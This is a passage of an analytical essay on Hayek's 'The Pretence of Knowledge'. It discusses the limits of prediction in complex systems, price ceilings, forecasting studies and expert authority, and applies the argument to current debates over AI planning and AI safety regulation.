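Both factors are positive, so there is a shortage whatever their exact values. With $a = 100$, $b = 2$, $c = 10$ and $d = 1$, the market price is 30 and people trade 40 units. Under a ceiling of 20, buyers want 60 units and sellers offer 30, which leaves a shortage of 30 units.

A second market has $a = 46$, $b = 0.2$, $c = 37$ and $d = 0.1$. The price is again 30 and people again trade 40 units, so the two markets look the same to an observer. But in this market a ceiling of 20 causes a shortage of only 3 units. To predict the size of the shortage, economists have to know how strongly buyers and sellers react to a change in price, which they cannot observe while the price stays the same.

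Economists estimate such reactions from times when prices did change, but Hayek objected to treating the estimates as constants. In a postscript to the 1964 essay, he pointed out that a relation between two variables in a complex system changes whenever any of the other variables does. This is a good description of what happened to the Phillips curve once people expected inflation. But estimates can be useful even if they aren't constant. Last year's estimates of $b$ and $d$ may well be good enough for next month, and a government deciding whether to ration the good would want to know whether it will be short of 3 units or 30.

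### What would refute a pattern prediction

Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are falsifiable. The prediction that price ceilings cause shortages, for example, would be falsified if a government capped a price below the market level and everyone who wanted the good at that price could still buy it. His audience would have remembered such a shortage from the winter before, when American drivers queued for petrol under price controls.

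A failed prediction is easy to explain away. If no queue forms, the economist can say that demand must have fallen. In the first market, a fall in $a$ from 100 to 70 lowers the market price to 20, and a ceiling of 20 then causes no shortage. Without separate evidence about demand, nobody can tell whether this explanation is true.

Hayek admitted that falsifiability declines as theories deal with more complex things, and called this "the price we have to pay" for studying them. Popper's work shows that this happens because each quantity a theory leaves open makes it compatible with more observations. Three points are enough to fix a circle, so a fourth can refute the theory that a planet moves in one. Refuting the theory that it moves in an ellipse takes at least six points, because five are needed to fix the ellipse.

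Predictions of patterns can still sometimes be tested precisely. The introduction to a reprint of *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* gives the example of chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences lead to completely different outcomes. Scientists can't predict the state of such a system at a distant moment, but they may be able to predict where orderly behaviour gives way to disorder, and they can measure that. The price ceiling example also has such a boundary. If the government raises the ceiling step by step, the shortage should disappear at 30 in both markets, even though it was initially ten times larger in one of them.

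Hayek's theory of unemployment is harder to test. In the lecture he said that it "might be proved false", for instance if a general rise in wages with a constant supply of money caused no unemployment. A few paragraphs later he said that economists can't statistically test the claim that deviations from equilibrium prices stop some goods and services from selling, because nobody can measure the deviations. These statements are consistent, since the first is about the effect of raising wages and the second is about the cause of existing unemployment. But his claim about the cause was his reason for calling the dominant theory false. The wage test does little to decide between the two theories, because a textbook Keynesian model with a fixed supply of money also predicts that a general rise in wages will reduce employment. Hayek's theory could fail that test, but passing it would not show that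 he was right and the Keynesians wrong.

In a laboratory, economists can measure how far prices deviate from equilibrium. From 1956, the economist Vernon Smith ran small classroom markets in which he gave each student a card with a private cost or value. Because he knew every card, he could calculate the equilibrium price, which none of the students had enough information to do. Actual prices usually moved close to it within a few rounds of trading. This supports Hayek's general account of how competitive prices adjust, although economists cannot calculate the equilibrium in a national labour market because they do not know every participant's costs and values.

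### Missing data and missing theory

According to the lecture, the main difficulty with complex phenomena is finding out the particular facts rather than formulating theories. Scheall argues in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* (2015) that Hayek's own writings imply a second difficulty, which is that the theory may also be incomplete. He calls these the data problem and the theory problem. Hayek had written in 1956 that a single discipline can hardly ever deal adequately with an event in society. If that is so, an economist who had all the data that economic theory requires might still be unable to predict the event.

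An incomplete theory can get even the pattern wrong. The equations for the price ceiling are based on the assumption that many sellers compete. A single seller may have been keeping his price up by selling less than he profitably could, and a ceiling can then lead him to sell more, without causing a shortage. An economist who used the equations for competing sellers could wrongly predict a shortage even with perfect knowledge of the buyers and the seller's costs.

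When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with others across the border in Pennsylvania and found no fall in employment. One explanation is that employers with few competitors had been holding wages down. Other economists disputed the data, and the debate over minimum wages continues. Hayek said that his account of unemployment relied on facts of everyday experience. It is a familiar fact that people buy less of something when its price rises, but even this may not be enough to predict whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

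Scheall also compares theories by how much they rule out. A theory that covers every relevant cause but has no data outlines the whole pattern, while one that covers only a few causes, with good data on each, fills in part of the pattern in detail. Scheall shows that we can't say in general which rules out more. This resembles the dispute between Hayek and the builders of macroeconometric models, and it suggests that Hayek could not win that dispute by pointing to complexity alone. He said he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to false precision, but that assumes his theory was the true one.

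There is no sharp line between simple and complex sciences. Scheall points out that every science lacks some data and some theory, and that scientists in any field can protect a theory by adding an assumption. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. Hayek knew that the difference was one of degree, and both of his essays allow for it. So calling a subject complex doesn't settle how well people can predict it, which they have to find out by trying.

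### Predicting what people will share

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times Twitter users would share a post, using only information available before anyone had shared it. They had far more data than economists usually get: 852 million posts by 51 million users, all from February 2015 and with links to 100 popular English-language websites. They fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

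They scored the models by $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average. The post's topic hardly helped, and even with the past success of the same link $R^2$ stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. The user's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million posts with complete information. Adding everything else made little difference, and more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

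To see whether better data could close the gap, Martin and colleagues simulated billions of such cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. They gave the predictor perfect knowledge of who started each cascade and how infectious the content was. When all content was equally infectious, the best possible $R^2$ was about 0.93. It fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent around a low average, probably because a few highly infectious items produced large and erratic cascades.

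These ceilings don't show that prediction is impossible in principle. The simulated users passed things on at random, so even a perfect predictor could know only the odds. Hayek would presumably have said that the randomness stands for facts nobody has, such as whether a given user was paying attention at the time, much like the condition of the players in his example of a ball game.

An earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues describe is closer to the bookmaker's case. Its best model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, but its predictions were almost exactly right on average. Hayek was right to expect that individual outcomes would be hard to predict. But he had not expected much from averages in a system full of connections, and here the model could predict a set of them.

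More recent work mostly confirms that success is hard to predict in advance. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unknown songs in several separate "worlds". Each world had the same songs, and people could see how popular each song was only in their own world. The final rankings differed a great deal between worlds. The review also describes a study of Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter, which found that early growth predicts later popularity well and that predictions are much worse without data on early growth.

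*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) compares models on data from Bluesky and Reddit. The models predict from the first part of each cascade, which is an easier task than the one Martin and colleagues attempted, but some of the older models still do no better than guessing the average.

The most optimistic result comes from *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies networks of AI programs that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The researchers measured how a single program responds to different numbers of sharing contacts. From that they could predict how far a post would spread through the whole network and how many initial sharers it needed to take off. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts went wrong, so Hayek was right that connections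 matter. But the researchers didn't need full information about every element, which the lecture says specific predictions require in such systems. It helped that one program could stand in for all the others, which is seldom true of people.

### The weather

The atmosphere is highly complex, yet forecasts of it have improved greatly. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in 2015 that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so that a five-day forecast was as good as a four-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Weaver's faith in computers was justified here. This improvement is evidence against the claim that complexity alone makes a system unpredictable.

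Weather forecasting does not refute Hayek's argument, since he said that prediction would be fairly easy once somebody had collected the facts. Meteorologists can measure many of the facts they need, such as temperature, pressure and wind, and they know the physical laws that connect them. No instrument can record what a merchant would pay for tin if his usual supplier failed to deliver. Unlike weather forecasts, economic forecasts can also affect what they predict. If traders believe a forecast that wheat will be expensive next month, they buy it now, and the price goes up today.

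## Expert authority and the attempt to direct society

Governments also act on forecasts, and unlike traders they can compel other people to do the same. Hayek ended his lecture by warning of this danger, which he thought extended well beyond economics.

### From popular hopes to coercion

Hayek argued that the public has seen what physics can do and expects as much from the social sciences. Even if every good scientist admits the limits, he said, there will always be some people who "pretend, and perhaps honestly believe" that they can do more. Laymen can't tell the sound claims from the unsound, and experts often find it hard. A government that accepts an unsound claim may give some authority a new power to coerce people. Using this power interferes with the market and other spontaneous orders, which draw on dispersed knowledge that no authority has.

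If the public wants large promises, it will listen to the experts who make them. This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, since some of those experts will believe what they promise.

Hayek's claim that a false belief leads to new powers is less secure. The lecture's main example, the inflation of the 1970s, doesn't show this, since governments raised spending with budgets and central banks they already had. The American wage and price controls of 1971 fit better, because Congress had given the president the power to impose them only the year before. Hayek also said that using such a power is likely to impede spontaneous orders "even if such power is not in itself bad", but this surely depends on the power. An official who fixes the price of petrol removes a signal for drivers to economise, but one who stops a factory from poisoning a river doesn't suppress any price signal.

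Hayek worried less about overconfidence in the physical sciences, where he said one might not even want to discourage it, because the experiments may turn up something new. When the experiment is on society, other people have to live with it. He described the mood he feared as "dizzy with success", the title of a 1930 article in which Stalin blamed local officials for the excesses of forcing peasants onto collective farms.

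### The gardener and the craftsman

Hayek left room for government action. He said that people should use what they know to "cultivate a growth by providing the appropriate environment", as a gardener does, and should not try to shape results as a craftsman shapes his handiwork. Unlike a potter, who decides where all the clay goes, a gardener can't decide where a leaf will appear. She can still water, prune and pull up weeds, and for that work she only needs a pattern prediction, which tells her roughly what sort of plant she will get.

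Governing as a gardener tends plants still allows a good deal of regulation. Hayek had already compared the liberal to a gardener in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he accepted laws that limit working hours, ban poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use, as long as they bind all producers equally. He also accepted that prices fail where a factory's smoke harms people who have no dealings with its owner. But the comparison rules out deciding the outcome, such as the price of bread or the number of people who make furniture.

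Hayek's contrast between the craftsman, who shapes results, and the gardener, who provides the conditions for growth, is less helpful with policies that fall in between. A Keynesian could say that keeping total spending steady is a kind of gardening, since the government doesn't choose which jobs the spending supports. Hayek himself had once wanted central banks to keep the total flow of spending constant. In 1974 he complained that governments had stimulated spending far too much and in the wrong places, but people who accept the gardening comparison can still disagree about that.

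### An oath of humility

The evening before the lecture, Hayek had applied this worry about authority to himself. In his *Banquet speech* (1974), he said that the prize gives a person "an authority which in economics no man ought to possess". He argued that a physicist mainly influences other physicists, who soon correct him if he exceeds his competence, while an economist mainly influences politicians, journalists, civil servants and the public, who are in no position to correct him. The press asks him about every problem of society, and he may come to believe that he can answer. Hayek was "almost inclined" to suggest that laureates swear an oath never to exceed the limits of their competence in public.

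Some evidence supports this worry. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about twenty years. He reported in 2005 that the experts most in demand were more overconfident than the others.

Hayek would have had trouble keeping his proposed oath, not to speak publicly beyond one's competence, in the lecture he gave the next day. He said there that psychology, psychiatry and some branches of sociology suffered from scientism even more than economics did. He added "if I am not mistaken", and he had published a book on theoretical psychology in 1952, but he had no such standing in psychiatry. He was also not an expert on modelling the world's resources, the field from which he took his example of how people misuse the prestige of science.

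### *The Limits to Growth*

Hayek's example was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows and three co-authors. They used a computer model called World3, which linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) summarizes their conclusion that if growth continued without regard for environmental costs, food supplies, living standards and finally population would fall sharply in the twenty-first century. In another scenario, a "stabilized world", people avoided collapse. Hayek didn't discuss any of this, but complained that the media had ignored "devastating criticism" from experts, and referred readers to the economists Wilfred Beckerman and Gottfried Haberler. Economists, including Robert Solow in 1973, commonly objected that the model had no working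 price system, so nothing in it made people economise on a scarce metal as they do in Hayek's story about tin. This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that the book claimed false precision. Meadows and her co-authors had said that their graphs showed tendencies and were not exact predictions for particular years, which comes close to what Hayek called a pattern prediction.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared later versions of the scenarios with data. The two that fitted best were one with twice the original resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The stabilized world fitted worst. But the scenarios mostly separate only after 2020, so the data could not show which decline to expect, if any. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to match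 the data better and still got a collapse beginning in the coming decade, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, Nebel and colleagues varied 35 parameters to fit eight series of data. A model with so many parameters can follow fifty years of growth closely and still be wrong about what comes next. "Devastating" now looks too strong, but the predicted collapse, which made the book famous, has not yet been tested.

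### Hayek's own confidence

Critics can use Hayek's lecture against him. He warned laymen about experts who claim to know too much, but in the same lecture, with the prestige of a new Nobel prize, he told them that his account of unemployment was the "correct explanation" and that the dominant theory was false.

Hayek could reply that he claimed much less than his opponents did, since his theory gave no numbers and he admitted that its content was "somewhat limited". He also wavered about the explanation he had called correct, describing it a few pages later as "probably the true cause". But someone can be vague about the details of a theory and still be confident that it is right, and Hayek did tell governments that substantial unemployment was inescapable.

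His later proposals raise a similar difficulty. In 1976 he suggested letting private banks issue competing currencies. In 1979 he published a model constitution with a legislative chamber whose members would serve fifteen-year terms. Each citizen would vote for its members only once, at age 45. These proposals change rules, so they count as gardening, but no one could have known how either would turn out. If Hayek was overconfident, that would be another example of what he warned about and wouldn't make the warning wrong.

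### When leaving things alone does harm

A government also lacks full knowledge when it decides to do nothing. Scott Alexander made this point in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the future of AI, and that at some point "your inner Hayekian" should pull you away from worrying about catastrophe. Alexander called it a fallacy to go from "we can't know what will happen" to "it will be fine". He is right, and the argument applies outside AI too, because ignorance alone is no reason to prefer the status quo.

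Hayek's argument relies on a real asymmetry between private mistakes and those of an authority. A firm that misjudges its market loses money while its rivals try something else, but when an authority imposes a mistake on everyone, there may be no rival left to show that it was a mistake. This argument is good where private mistakes stay small, but much weaker for a bank failure that brings down other banks, or for any harm that nobody can undo.

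Spontaneous orders can also do harm while working normally. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes markets and bureaucracies as vast machineries that are "incapable of caring if they crush the powerless". Hayek would have accepted this about markets, since he never said they reward merit, but he thought the alternative was worse. A reader can accept that we can't design a better market and still want unemployment insurance, which the lecture doesn't rule out.

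Hayek's warning was about coercion, and even a powerful firm can't usually coerce its customers, although he did blame monopolists along with governments for distorting prices. But private bodies also write rules that others have to live with. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. This simplification was part of the market itself. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix in just enough good wheat to lift a poor batch into a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, use the case to show that any system that simplifies information helps some people at the expense of others.

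### Can AI find the missing facts?

Hayek thought the obstacle to prediction was collecting the facts, not computing with them. People in the AI industry now disagree about whether that obstacle will last. *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that in one possible future AI systems might decide how to distribute resources to people, though Amodei acknowledged deep uncertainty about this. But Thinking Machines, another AI company, cited Hayek to argue that more intelligence at the centre would not make central planning work. Donald Boudreaux, an economist who blogs as DBx (2026), quoted the company's statement and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

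In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case that AI does change something. In a chain of cafés, for example, each manager knows her neighbourhood's tastes, while headquarters can coordinate the cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what her customers like, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. If she can't pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, because it can't use them well without her. So she should own them, which is Hayek's conclusion.

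AI weakens this conclusion in two ways. It can turn know-how into data that headquarters can own, for example by learning from sales records or from recordings of skilled workers. It also lets headquarters handle more information. Suppose there are $N$ similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of $K$ of them. Once the knowledge is transferable, central ownership is more efficient whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

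where $\lambda$ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and $\alpha$ is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could achieve without headquarters. With ten cafés and $\alpha = 0.5$, coordination has to multiply the value by about 3.2 if headquarters can follow only five cafés, but by only 1.6 if it can follow all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that this began long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and managers there chose what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because rare situations leave little data, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a human to decide. But they expect such cases to shrink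 as a share of the economy.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. In a franchise, he argues, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. A restaurant owner with a good AI system might forecast demand as well as a chain does and not need to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but think the gains from coordination will still favour the centre where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

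Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from their model, and these seem more important than the word suggests. Walmart has data on what its customers bought at the prices that it and its rivals charged, and it pays its suppliers prices that other buyers helped to set. A planner who replaced all these firms would lose the source of that data. The evidence supports larger and more centralized firms within a market, but it doesn't show that an economy could do without one.

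Acemoglu (2023) adds that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as they adapt to change, as well as how they use it. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, note that a planning AI would have to model other AIs that buy and sell. If so, AI would make the economy harder to plan even as it helped the planner.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that missing facts are the whole problem. They regard a large language model as a compressed summary of a huge body of text, and every such summary leaves things out. Much of people's frustration with bureaucracy comes from conflicting demands, such as speed and fairness, that have no common measure, and AI doesn't supply one. Farrell and Shalizi also recall that officials in Maoist China exaggerated their provinces' harvests. The central government took crops based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A better computer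 in Beijing would have worked from the same false reports, unless it had some way to check them.

### Who is pretending to know about AI?

By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter calling for controls on the pace of development, and several chief executives had asked governments to help slow some of it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer cited Hayek's lecture against such calls in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. These calls stem from fears about "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. Thierer argues that no one can solve alignment like an equation, and asks whose values the systems would follow and who would impose them. He fears that governments will use the problem as a pretext to control the economy. The proposals he has in mind include pauses enforced by treaty, compulsory "kill switches", nationalizing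 the leading labs, and licences like those for new medicines.

Thierer's argument has a basis in Hayek's text, because experts warn of a danger that laymen can't assess, and governments gain powers they may not give back. His argument is strongest against nationalization, since officials would then have to decide what to build and for whom. It is weaker against a rule that developers must test a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Writing such a rule doesn't require a plan for society, and the rule resembles the precautions with poisons that Hayek accepted in 1944. Two sentences before the passage Thierer quotes, Hayek recommends using knowledge as a gardener does. A pause in development is harder to classify, because it doesn't prescribe what anyone should make but does require somebody to know when to end it.

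Others think the developers are the overconfident ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that AI companies don't dispute that they can't fully explain their systems, but argue that people needn't fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames harms from AI on "reckless experiments" in pursuit of superintelligence.

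Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, makes a related argument based on Hayek's 1945 essay on knowledge. In a software firm, a developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, while a manager knows who the users are and what could hurt them. Neither sees the privacy problem, and the firm has nothing like a price to bring together what they know. If Gogoll is right, a company that vouches for the safety of its product may be claiming knowledge that no one in the company has put together.

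The lecture supports this reading only in part. Hayek thought people use something they don't understand every time they rely on a market, and doing so is not a pretence of knowledge. The pretence begins when a developer who can't explain a system promises that it will work as intended. Hayek's tolerance for overconfident experiments in the physical sciences might cover laboratory work, but it fits less well once a company releases a system to millions of people, because others then have to live with the result whether or not they use the system. Still, the company can't coerce them, and Hayek worried most about coercive power.

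Hayek's banquet speech applies more directly to the builders of AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that they have made themselves indispensable by presenting themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians." Hayek thought no economist should have this kind of authority over laymen, and a chief executive can use it to ask for regulation as easily as to oppose it.

Some writers want rules that depend less on prediction. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) wants governments to watch closely and step in quickly when evidence of harm appears, rather than make rules against speculative harms. A post at the Yale Journal on Regulation describes how American states have done something similar with charging stations for electric cars. Florida first let electricity companies build them at their customers' expense, then reversed that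 policy in 2024, while Texas generally barred those companies from owning public chargers. Each state could learn from the others.

This method probably fits Hayek's advice to cultivate society as a gardener tends plants, but it works only if people can survive and correct their mistakes. Many who want a pause believe that a serious AI failure might not be that kind of mistake. The lecture gives little guidance on this danger, because the threat to civilization that Hayek had in mind was an attempt to control society.
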